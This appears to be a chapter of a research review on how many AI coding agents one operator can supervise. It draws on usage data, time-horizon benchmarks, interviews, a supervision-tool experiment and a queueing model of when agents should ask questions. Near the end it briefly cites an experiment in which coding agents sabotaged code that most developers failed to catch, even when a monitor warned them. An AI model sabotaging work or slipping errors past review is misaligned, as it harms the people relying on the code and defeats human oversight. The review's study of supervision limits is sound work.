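Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and varied little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

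Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* finds a similar pattern for the same agent, using data from a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. The median was one minute, the 95th percentile eight minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. The formula can't produce a value below one minute, so the median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. Because the distribution is so skewed, neither the median nor the extreme can replace the average that the fan-out equation needs.

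Turn length resembles activity time, but it also counts time spent on the wrong work. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so the operator may have to respond several times within one turn, which makes the turn longer than the neglect time. Turn length can also exceed neglect time when the agent is waiting for something other than its operator. Jellyfish Research found one run of more than three hours in which the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. The operator was free during that wait, so it counts towards fan-out, but it is weak evidence of how long the agent can work well.

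A turn can also end well before the agent reaches its limit, because many tasks are small. A faster model finishes the same task sooner, and so does an agent that divides the work among parallel subagents. Anthropic offers a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If a 45-second turn consisted entirely of generating output, this mode would cut it to 18 seconds with no change in the agent's ability. Greater speed lowered fan-out in the same way for Olsen and Wood's robots.

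Anthropic observed that the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when it released new models, and inferred that people were giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. Perkins and colleagues describe the same gap between an operator's estimate of a robot's ability and the ability itself. The inference is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that larger tasks or product changes could also produce smooth growth, and the company has an interest in people delegating more. Jellyfish Research concluded instead that a new model, Opus 4.7, had extended the longest runs. In its data, however, the new model's runs rose briefly above 150 minutes and then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes typical of the old model.

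### Interruptions and approvals

New users, with about ten sessions of experience, interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Some interruptions seem to mark the point at which an operator judged that they had neglected the agent for too long, but people also interrupt for other reasons. The table lists the most common reasons in Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude classified. The last column is an interpretation.

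| Reason for interrupting | Share | Had neglect time ended? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Probably |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Probably |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step | 7% | No |
| The requirements had changed | 5% | No |

On this reading, about half of the interruptions mark a failure, which comes to between 2% and 4% of turns. This figure includes only failures caught in progress, not errors that were found later or never found.

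The agent also stopped to consult the user, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. The most common reasons were to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) and to clarify a vague request (13%). Another 12% were for missing passwords or access. An operator could often prevent these stops by providing both at the start, so some short turns reflect poor preparation more than a limit of the agent.

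Approval data show how closely people control each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. These users also interrupted more as they gained experience, and Anthropic concluded that they had moved from approving actions to monitoring the work. A long turn without approvals counts as neglect only if the operator has turned to something else.

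Jellyfish Research estimated how much of each turn involved a person. In 83% of the longest turns, the share was 30% or less. If each agent took up 30% of an operator's time, fan-out would be only 3.3, before counting time spent reviewing the finished work. The data also don't show whether a person stopped a run or added information to it.

Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of progress than turn length alone, because the agent needed less help and achieved more. But these figures don't include how long each intervention took. If the average intervention had lengthened from two minutes to four, the time an operator spent on interventions per session would have risen from 10.8 minutes to 13.2.

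Neglect tolerance and interaction time also depend on who gives the instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which typically had about four turns each. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from a person with expert knowledge of the task, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. The comparison adjusted for the kind and value of the work, though people with different expertise may still have brought different problems. "Verified" means that the transcript contained hard evidence of success, such as passed tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code or threw it away, so a session with an unnoticed error could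 still count as a success.

### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays people to do most of the tasks, runs each agent on the tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length where the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

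A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent runs for 16 hours. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, but it doesn't publish running times because they vary with the equipment and setup. Converting a horizon into a possible neglect time therefore requires assuming how fast the agent works.

The required success rate matters even more. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, gives a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an 80% horizon of 4 hours. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so the chance of success on a task of *H* hours has the form

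*p* = 1 / (1 + (*H* / 16)<sup>*k*</sup>).

For *p* to be 0.8 at 4 hours, *k* must be 1. The table uses this curve to estimate horizons for stricter standards and assumes the agent works five times as fast as a person.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time | Agent's running time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 21 minutes |
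| 95% | 51 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

An operator might leave this agent for three hours if a bad result is easy to discard, but might have to return after a few minutes if the agent's mistakes reach customers. Marcus makes the related criticism that people can learn nothing about reliable performance from a 50% standard.

The top and bottom of the table are the least certain. METR (2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using, in which only 31 of 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At the other end, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*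 (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the agents. A smooth curve fits this range badly, so the ten-minute figure is only illustrative.

An agent with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and consistently fail on others. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who could recognize the first group could safely leave the agent alone on those tasks, but a single average horizon for every kind of work would not reflect this.

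#### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score their results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of other differences from real work, including that no task involves other agents and very few penalize mistakes. METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remained weaker at tasks that required judgment than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

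OpenAI's data on its own researchers come closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models, 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. An operator could therefore leave a monitoring agent alone with more confidence than a coding agent, even if both used the same model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

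These percentages don't show when the unsuccessful agents needed help. An agent that asks a question after two minutes and one that goes wrong after two hours both count as failures, but the second leaves its operator free for 60 times as long and probably creates more work to repair.

Using company data, Naam estimated the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Both estimates are far below the four hours he gives for METR's tests, even though the OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. The models and methods differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an operator who planned around four-hour tasks would be taking a considerable risk. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 16-minute task in just over three minutes.

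### A worked estimate

Anthropic's two turn lengths show how much depends on interaction time, which has to be assumed here. Suppose a 45-second run needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, for reading a short answer and typing the next instruction. The simple equation gives

*FO* = 45 / 30 + 1 = 2.5.

Now suppose a 45-minute run needs 15 minutes, mostly for review:

*FO* = 45 / 15 + 1 = 4.

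The second run is 60 times as long, but fan-out rises by only 60% because interaction time also grows 30-fold. The table shows other assumptions about the same 45-minute run.

| Attention per 45-minute run | Fan-out |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 91 |
| 5 minutes | 10 |
| 15 minutes | 4 |
| 45 minutes | 2 |
| 90 minutes | 1.5 |

The first row combines the length of the longest turns with the attention that short turns need. It would be right only if the operator accepted 45 minutes of work after looking at it for half a minute.

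Review probably takes longer when there is more to review. Suppose each episode needs a fixed 15 seconds plus 20 seconds for every minute the agent ran. This gives exactly 30 seconds for the short run and just over 15 minutes for the long one. With *a* for the fixed part and *b* for the operator's time per unit of running time,

*FO* = *NT* / (*a* + *b* × *NT*) + 1.

As runs get longer, *a* matters less and fan-out approaches 1/*b* + 1. Here *b* is one third, so the limit is 4, and the 45-minute run has almost reached it. Doubling the run to 90 minutes would add less than 0.05, while halving *b*, the review time per minute of work, would raise the limit to 7. Once runs are this long, making results easier to check increases fan-out more than making agents run longer.

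Some results may be too large to check properly. In the Jellyfish Research data, the longest turns with little human involvement added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code. At a hypothetical rate of 1,000 lines an hour, an operator would need almost 12 hours to review a turn of that size. Fan-out would then be barely above 1, unless the operator relied on tests or read only a sample.

Skipping part of the review can leave errors that take the operator longer to fix later. If the operator spends 5 minutes on each 45-minute run instead of 15, fan-out appears to be 10. But if this quick review misses an error in one run out of four, and each error later takes an hour to fix, repairs add an average of 15 minutes per run. The true interaction time is then 20 minutes and fan-out is 3.25, compared with 4 for the longer review if it leaves no errors to fix later.

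A finished agent is idle during its review, like the factory robot during setup, so an operator with a fan-out of 4 looks after four agents but has only three running at any moment. Irregular timing reduces the number running further. In the queueing model used earlier for robots, with runs averaging 45 minutes and reviews averaging 15, about 2.4 of the four agents would be running on average, and a finished run would wait an average of 16 minutes for its review to begin.

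### A measurement protocol

Researchers could replace these assumptions with measurements by adapting the experiments on neglect curves. Nobody has yet validated the protocol proposed below.

Researchers should first choose one kind of task and set a quality threshold before any agent starts. A code change might meet the threshold if it does what the task requires, breaks nothing else and needs no more than ten minutes of repair, and a spreadsheet might meet it if every total is correct. Researchers should also measure how long the operator takes to restate the task and start again, because a repair that takes longer than this is not worthwhile.

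The log should record when the operator starts writing the task and sends it, when the agent asks a question or stops, and when the operator returns, starts the review and accepts the result. It should also record which window the operator has open, because reading produces no clicks. The software should save a copy of the files every few minutes. If someone later finds an error, researchers can find the first copy that contains it and date the end of neglect to within a few minutes.

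Operators who choose when to return to an agent do so when they feel uneasy, so the researchers should decide how long each agent goes unattended. As in the Brigham Young experiments, the computer could lock the operator out for a random period, such as 5, 15, 45 or 90 minutes, and provide other work in the meantime. The agent needs either a list of tasks or one task long enough to fill the longest period. If it asks a question during the lockout, the log records the end of its neglect time, and the operator answers after the lockout.

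Researchers can copy a software agent partway through a task, which they can't do with a robot, and so compare two lengths of neglect from the same starting point. For example, they can copy the agent's files and conversation after 15 minutes, let one operator take over the copy, and leave the original running until 45 minutes. Language models can respond differently to identical instructions, so each task still needs several runs.

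Review time should run from when the operator opens the result until they accept it, including every correction. A second reviewer, who doesn't know how long the agent was unattended, should then check the same work without a time limit. Planting known errors in some results would show how many the operator misses. If operators find 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, there are probably about 15 real errors in total, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Interaction time should include the time to repair anything the operator missed.

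The results might look like this invented example:

| Time unattended | Runs that meet the threshold | Average operator time per run, with repairs | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 4 minutes | 2.25 |
| 15 minutes | 90% | 6 minutes | 3.5 |
| 45 minutes | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 90 minutes | 60% | 40 minutes | 3.25 |

Fan-out is highest when the operator returns after 45 minutes, because after longer absences repair time grows faster than the time gained. An employer who required 90% of runs to meet the threshold would have to choose 15 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 3.5. With only 30 runs at each length, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from 90%. Researchers would need several hundred runs for each kind of task to choose between those two rows with confidence.

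## People supervising several software agents at once

Until researchers collect such measurements, the evidence on how many agents one person can supervise comes from interviews, usage records and short experiments. Most of it describes concurrency, the number of agents running at once, which can be far higher than the number the operator supervises adequately.

### What experienced developers do

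In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. Each person's maximum was between three and eight sessions at once, except that one person also described sending small, isolated jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

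They typically started another agent to fill the time they spent waiting for the first, which the fan-out model calls free time. That time could run out quickly. A developer with five or six agents reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it, which suggests a utilization close to 100%. People most often missed errors and requests for clarification, although these signals needed an immediate response. An agent could therefore stand idle because its operator hadn't noticed its question, as happened with Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft.

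Running three agents at once was a common habit in this group, but nobody tested whether people would have achieved more with two or five, so three is not a measured limit. Half of the 14 people were PhD interns.

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier, in July and August 2025, rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks and concentrated on reviewing the results. When they caught a mistake midway, correcting the agent didn't always work, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Intervening early may therefore save less time with a software agent than with a robot that the operator can steer around an obstacle.

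Review could also take several rounds. When an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to check all the code again, because the agent might have changed something else. If a third of all results fail review, including results the agent has already revised, each task needs 1.5 reviews on average. In the previous section's example of a 45-minute run, this would raise review time from 15 to 22.5 minutes and lower fan-out from 4 to 3, ignoring the time the agent spends on fixes.

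How closely developers checked the work depended on its purpose. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The same person's fan-out could therefore vary from task to task. Some developers also saved time by checking the agent's plan instead of its code, or by trusting the agent when they didn't know the programming language and so were less able to spot errors.

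Twelve of the 17 people worked for the same company, and their tasks were small. People whose agents run for hours may have more reason to check on them partway through.

### An experiment with a supervision tool

Long and colleagues built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to reduce the work their interviewees had described. Before any agent starts, it checks the task list, warns if two tasks would change the same file and proposes an order. While the agents run, it records what each has done and shows all the agents on one screen. When an agent needs an answer, its card turns yellow and blinks.

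They tested the tool in August 2026 with 16 developers, nearly all fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each person worked on two small apps, one with the tool and one with an ordinary coding assistant. For each app, they had 20 minutes to complete six tickets, which are written requests for software changes. Two of the tickets required changes to the same file, and another two required changes that had to fit together.

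| Average per participant | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

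All but the last two differences in the table were statistically significant. Tickets per minute rose by 63% but peak concurrency by only 41%, so running more agents probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Participants may also have lost less time to conflicts between tasks. The experiment tested the tool as a whole, so it can't show which part helped.

The 63% gain excludes much of an operator's normal work. Participants didn't have to review the code or merge the agents' separate changes into one version of the software. They completed a ticket every 3.7 minutes without the tool and every 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket had also needed three minutes of review, and nobody could review while the agents were working, the gain would have been 27%. It would have been smaller still if the faster work contained more errors. The researchers didn't measure errors beyond a light check that participants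 had made the changes.

The dashboard made it easier to see that an agent needed help, but participants did not report significantly more success in helping it. Some felt they knew the code less well because they no longer had to reconstruct what each agent was doing. One said they ended up "not thinking as hard". The dashboard may therefore shorten the time agents wait for someone to notice they need help, while making some interactions longer. The 20-minute sessions were too short to test this properly, since participants had little time to forget what their agents were doing.

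### Agents running and agents supervised

Usage records cover many more people but contain less information about supervision. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analyzed OpenAI's records of Codex, its agent for coding and office work. They counted two agents as concurrent if the agents worked in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

In the week before June 11, 2026, 64% of people with individual accounts and 67% of those with business accounts never ran two agents at once. Most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's employees, only 11% never ran two at once, and almost 29% ran five or more. OpenAI's staff can use the agents without limit and know the technology unusually well, so their habits are a poor guide to other workplaces.

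Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that more than 60% of users run several Codex tasks at once at some point during the day, a much higher figure from about the same time. People have fewer chances to overlap tasks in a day than in a week, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. The higher one may cover only people active on a given day, who probably use Codex more heavily, or it may count shorter overlaps.

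Neither figure shows whether anyone checked the work. The most active 1% of OpenAI employees ran at least about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. At the review rate assumed in the previous section, 20 seconds for every minute an agent runs, checking 71 hours of work would take almost 24 hours. To finish in an eight-hour day, a person could spend no more than about seven seconds per minute of agent work. Agents spent some of those 71 hours waiting for other software, and not all output needs close reading, so this doesn't prove that the work went unchecked. But the 71-hour figure doesn't show that each of these people can supervise three agents day and night.

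Peak concurrency can also change while the amount of supervision stays the same. If each agent runs for 45 minutes and each result takes 15 minutes to review, an operator can review 32 results in eight hours, the product of 24 hours of agent work. The operator could keep three agents running throughout the day, or start 32 in the evening and review their results the next day. Peak concurrency is about three with the first schedule and 32 with the second, but the operator supervises the same amount of work. Starting 64 agents in the evening would double peak concurrency and leave half the results unreviewed at the end of the next day.

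*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) cites an October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff by Wilmers and colleagues, which describes employees who receive competing requests from their agents and develop tools to sort them. Such tools have to rank the agents' questions by priority and identify those the agents should not have asked.

### When an agent should ask

Wang, Liu and Wang built a mathematical model of these decisions. In it, several agents share one person, and each agent lacks one piece of information. For example, an agent comparing suppliers for a manager may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search old orders for the answer, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or ask the manager. After asking, it can keep searching or working, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the manager replies. The boats in the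 earlier queueing study could only decide whether to join the queue.

In each time step, an agent can either search once or do one unit of work. The person is available with probability *a* and, when available, can answer one question. Each unfinished task adds a penalty of *w* per step. Each search adds *c*, each question adds a penalty for interrupting the person, and each answer adds η for the person's time. The aim is to minimize the expected total penalty.

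Let *p* be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should keep searching while the person is unavailable as long as

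*q*(*k*) × (η + *w* / *a*) > *c*.

The left side is the expected saving, because a successful search avoids both the person's answer and the average wait of 1 / *a* steps for it. If delay and answers each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the person is available half the time, the agent should stop after five failed searches.

An agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply, whereas a search would interrupt that work. In one of the model's examples, giving the agent one unit of other work changes its best first move from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Judging agents by how rarely they ask would therefore discourage some useful questions.

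#### Why the order depends on all the questions

A simple system would score each question using only information about its own task, such as the task's urgency, and show the person the question with the highest score. Wang and colleagues prove with an example that no such score is always optimal. In the example, the person is always available, and the other agents can search for their answers while the person helps one of them. Each step of delay adds a penalty of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. The agent on task A has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, the agent on task B has a 10% chance, and the agent on task C can't find it. The table shows the expected total penalty for each choice of first question.

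| Tasks | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. When C is added, the person should answer B while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no fixed score for each task could produce both orders. The index for restless bandits also ranks each robot by itself, but rankings of this kind can still be good approximations.

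Finding the best policy exactly takes too long for large groups, so the researchers estimate the total cost from single tasks and pairs. If *V*<sub>i</sub> is the lowest expected cost of task *i* with its own person, and *V*<sub>ij</sub> is the lowest cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share one, the extra cost of sharing is

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = *V*<sub>ij</sub> − *V*<sub>i</sub> − *V*<sub>j</sub>.

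The estimate adds up *V*<sub>i</sub> for every task and Δ<sub>ij</sub> for every pair. At each step, the software chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

#### How much coordination saves

On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, this policy's cost was on average 0.07% higher than the best possible policy's. Its cost was 18% lower than that of a rule that always asks about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once before asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

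Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task, rather than from coordinating the agents. The researchers also tested a policy in which the software does this but ignores the delay that one task's question causes the others. Coordination saved only 1.1% compared with that policy. In a separate simulation, the benefit of coordination rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. Someone with three or four agents would therefore gain most from agents that judge sensibly when to ask, while central coordination would matter more with dozens.

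In a test with real language models, the agents chose suppliers and a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average compared with the policy that ignored the other tasks. But that condition included only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of supervision. It assumes that every answer is correct and that the agent always knows what information it lacks, so it doesn't cover an agent that confidently guesses the delivery time instead of asking. It also doesn't count the time a person needs to recall one task after working on another, and it assumes that the software can estimate how often the person will be available. Underestimating this availability made the coordinated policy slightly worse on average than the policy that ignored the other tasks.

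### Testing the robot model's assumptions

The original fan-out model assumes that tasks are independent and that the operator serves one robot at a time. To use it, a researcher must also be able to tell when performance declines and measure an interaction time that stays roughly constant as the team grows. Software agents meet some of these conditions better than others.

#### Independent tasks

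Developers can often make this assumption true by separating their agents' work, which is harder to do with robots that share a building. Eleven of the 14 people whom Long and colleagues interviewed divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output, and some gave each agent a separate copy of the files. Two ran agents in parallel only on different projects.

Separate copies postpone some conflicts until the operator merges them. One developer found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. This coordination demand can grow quickly because each pair of tasks is a possible conflict. If any two tasks had a 10% chance of conflicting and each conflict took 20 minutes to resolve, three agents would create an average of six minutes of extra work per round, and six agents would create 30. Researchers would need to measure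 merging time with different numbers of agents to find out how quickly it actually grows. The ParallelPilot experiment did not include merging.

#### Visible decline

This assumption fails most clearly for the silent errors described in the previous section. A stopped agent is easy to detect, and a good display can bring it to the operator's attention, but silent errors trigger no alert. Developers in the 2025 interviews relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run.

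Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads, so an operator couldn't read everything written by even one agent running continuously. They also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged the code. When a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% still accepted the code. Deliberate sabotage may be harder to spot than an ordinary mistake, so these percentages don't show how many ordinary errors people miss. To measure that, researchers need records of when errors begin in everyday work and how long they remain undiscovered.

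#### Stable interaction time

Interaction time is unlikely to stay constant, partly because operators forget what each agent has done. Of the 16 people in the ParallelPilot experiment, 15 had previously had trouble reconstructing their agents' decisions, and 11 had struggled to recall what the agents had already done. More agents should make these problems worse, as Olsen and Goodrich expected for robots.

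But busy operators may also check less, and their shorter reviews could hide any increase in interaction time. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the same people different numbers of agents and measure both review time and missed errors, which none of these studies did.

#### One operator, one agent at a time

A person can still think carefully about only one agent's work at a time, so the queueing models remain useful. But an agent can also get help without the operator, by searching for a missing fact, running tests or having another agent review its code. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if they agreed. Such checks could reduce the number of requests that reach the operator, although two agents may agree because they made the same mistake.

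One instruction can also serve many agents. Developers keep files of standing instructions that agents read before they start, so adding an answer to such a file may keep several agents from asking the same question later. This resembles a group command to robots, and dividing the time spent writing it among the agents could inflate fan-out in the same way. A realistic estimate needs separate counts of the problems that automated checks resolve correctly, those they pass to the operator and those they miss.
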